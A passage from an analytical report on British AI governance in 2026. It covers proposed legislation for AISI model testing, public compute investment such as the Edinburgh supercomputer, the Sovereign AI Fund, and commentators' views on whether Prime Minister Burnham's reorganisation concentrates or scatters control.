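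The bill would also have to specify what happens after a test. A law that only required companies to hand over their models would close just one of the gaps the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed. AISI would know more, but a company could still release a model that had performed badly in the test. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

AISI would presumably carry out the tests and the Treasury would pay, unless Parliament let the government charge the companies. AISI's extra £120 million would help, but testing under a legal right would also require lawyers and inspectors. A secretary of state or a new regulator would probably hold the legal powers.

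A dispute between Narayan and Reynolds over the bill would go to the AI committee, where Burnham could settle it. If a company refused to hand over a model, the case would go to court. No court could settle an objection from the White House, such as the one it made to AISI's access in September, so Burnham would have to negotiate.

### Public investment in computing capacity

The closure of DSIT made more difference in this case than in the other two. Suppose ministers wanted a new public supercomputer for AI research. DSIT could have planned it, bid for the money and overseen UKRI, which funds this kind of research equipment. After July, the Taskforce would say how much computing power the country's strategy needed, while BIST would make the bid and oversee UKRI. Narayan has a post in both, which should help them coordinate.

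The Treasury would then decide whether to provide the money, and it would examine the business case again before BIST signed a contract. UKRI and a university would probably build and run the machine, which would need planning permission. It would also use a lot of electricity, so the energy department and the company that plans the electricity grid would be involved.

The supercomputer planned for Edinburgh shows how much the Treasury's role matters. The Conservatives promised the machine in 2023, but in August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew £800 million for it, saying that its predecessors had never budgeted the money. Ministers revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million from a spending review. The project lost most of a year, even though both governments said they wanted Britain to lead in AI.

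Ministers could instead use the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in a private company that builds computing equipment. It is unclear who would make the final decision. City AM reported that the fund was going to BIST, but Raconteur, a business publication, reported that BIST and the Cabinet Office would share its governance. The two departments might therefore argue first over who was entitled to decide on an investment. If Reynolds and Healey disagreed about the money itself, only Burnham could settle it, and he would need a good reason to overrule his chancellor.

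### Whether control is concentrated or scattered

Commentators quickly drew opposite conclusions from the July plan. *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), written by the research firm Verdantix for business clients, emphasised the new minister, the move of AISI and Vallance's direct line to Burnham. It slightly overstated the change by saying that AISI belonged to the Taskforce, since the government announced them as separate bodies. Raconteur said that AI had its "highest seat in British government history" but that Burnham had abolished the ministry built to deliver it.

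The Spectator argued that the seat was worth very little, because ministers need a department behind them to get things done and those who merely attend cabinet have almost no power. It also objected to separating AI policy from the online safety of young people. It said this gave the hopes for growth to one department and the worries about harm to another, when a single secretary of state used to weigh them together.

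This is an opinion piece with no named sources, and its account of Nandy and Reynolds haggling over DSIT is hard to check. Its argument about trade-offs is better. When one department handles both sides of a question, its officials can work out a compromise before ministers get involved. When the question is split between two departments, their ministers have to meet to settle it, and that meeting may take a long time to happen. Three months after the reorganisation, MPs could not find out who was in charge of AI and copyright, which is good evidence for this argument.

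The best evidence for the other view comes from security. AISI wrote directly to the prime minister in November, and he acted on the letter the next day. Ministers restored AISI's access to American models in 17 days. It is hard to know whether DSIT would have done worse, but central responsibility did not slow the government down.

After the DWP attack, Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences, which a technology secretary could not have done on her own authority. But he needed the review partly because each department looks after its own systems.

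Phil Tinline, who has written a report on power for the Future Governance Forum, argues in *Andy Burnham’s great power struggle* that Britain has concentrated power it should have devolved and dispersed power it should have centralised. He was writing about Britain in general, but the distinction is useful for AI. Testing frontier models probably belongs at the centre, and running a chatbot for passport applicants does not. So the Home Office's ability to say no to the Taskforce isn't a failure of the July plan. Copyright and the Sovereign AI Fund are more worrying, because several departments share them and none clearly has the right to decide.

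The critics had a strong case that the reorganisation would cause delay. Raconteur noted Kendall's warning in January that Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI, and cited industry estimates that the reorganisation could take up six months of that time. Both numbers are rough and come from people who opposed the change or lost by it. If they are even nearly right, the new structure has to work much better than the old one to justify the delay.

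### Burnham's attention and his readiness

Most of Number 10's control over AI depends on the prime minister exercising it, because the Taskforce, the minister and the committee all get their authority from him. He gave AI little attention before July and much more by the end of November.

Burnham's speech to the Labour conference in September is weak evidence either way. The Institute for Government's *Andy Burnham has raised the bar for government* described it as setting "an ambitious direction for government", which is a judgment about the state as a whole, not about AI. His warning in New York the same month and the Budget are better evidence about his interest in AI, although Healey, not Burnham, announced the money.

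Burnham acted quickly at the end of November, but mostly after the attack on DWP. Self reported that Burnham planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether the committee still meets regularly once the attack is out of the news will show if his attention has lasted.

By December, commentators were asking whether Burnham was ready for what AI might do next. The Institute for Government published advice on preparing for disruption and a podcast with Alex Hern of The Economist, *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, which set out to discuss what the prime minister "or anyone else" could do before the next shock. No government has a tested plan for such a shock.

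The government had barely begun to prepare for AI's effect on jobs. The Budget's £10 million a year will pay for research into how AI changes work and what Britain should do about it. That is a sensible start, but it does not fund retraining, one of the ideas Burnham's advisers reportedly favoured before he took office.

The government was spending more on security but had little to offer the public directly. Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks. This is reasonable advice for anyone who can follow it, but people living from one benefit payment to the next have little money to put in a second account.

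Burnham's main answer to the larger risks is an international agreement, but the G20 summit he will host in Manchester is not until November 2027. Barker thought Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. AISI has found that the cyber abilities of AI models are growing fast, so the timetable may have to change.
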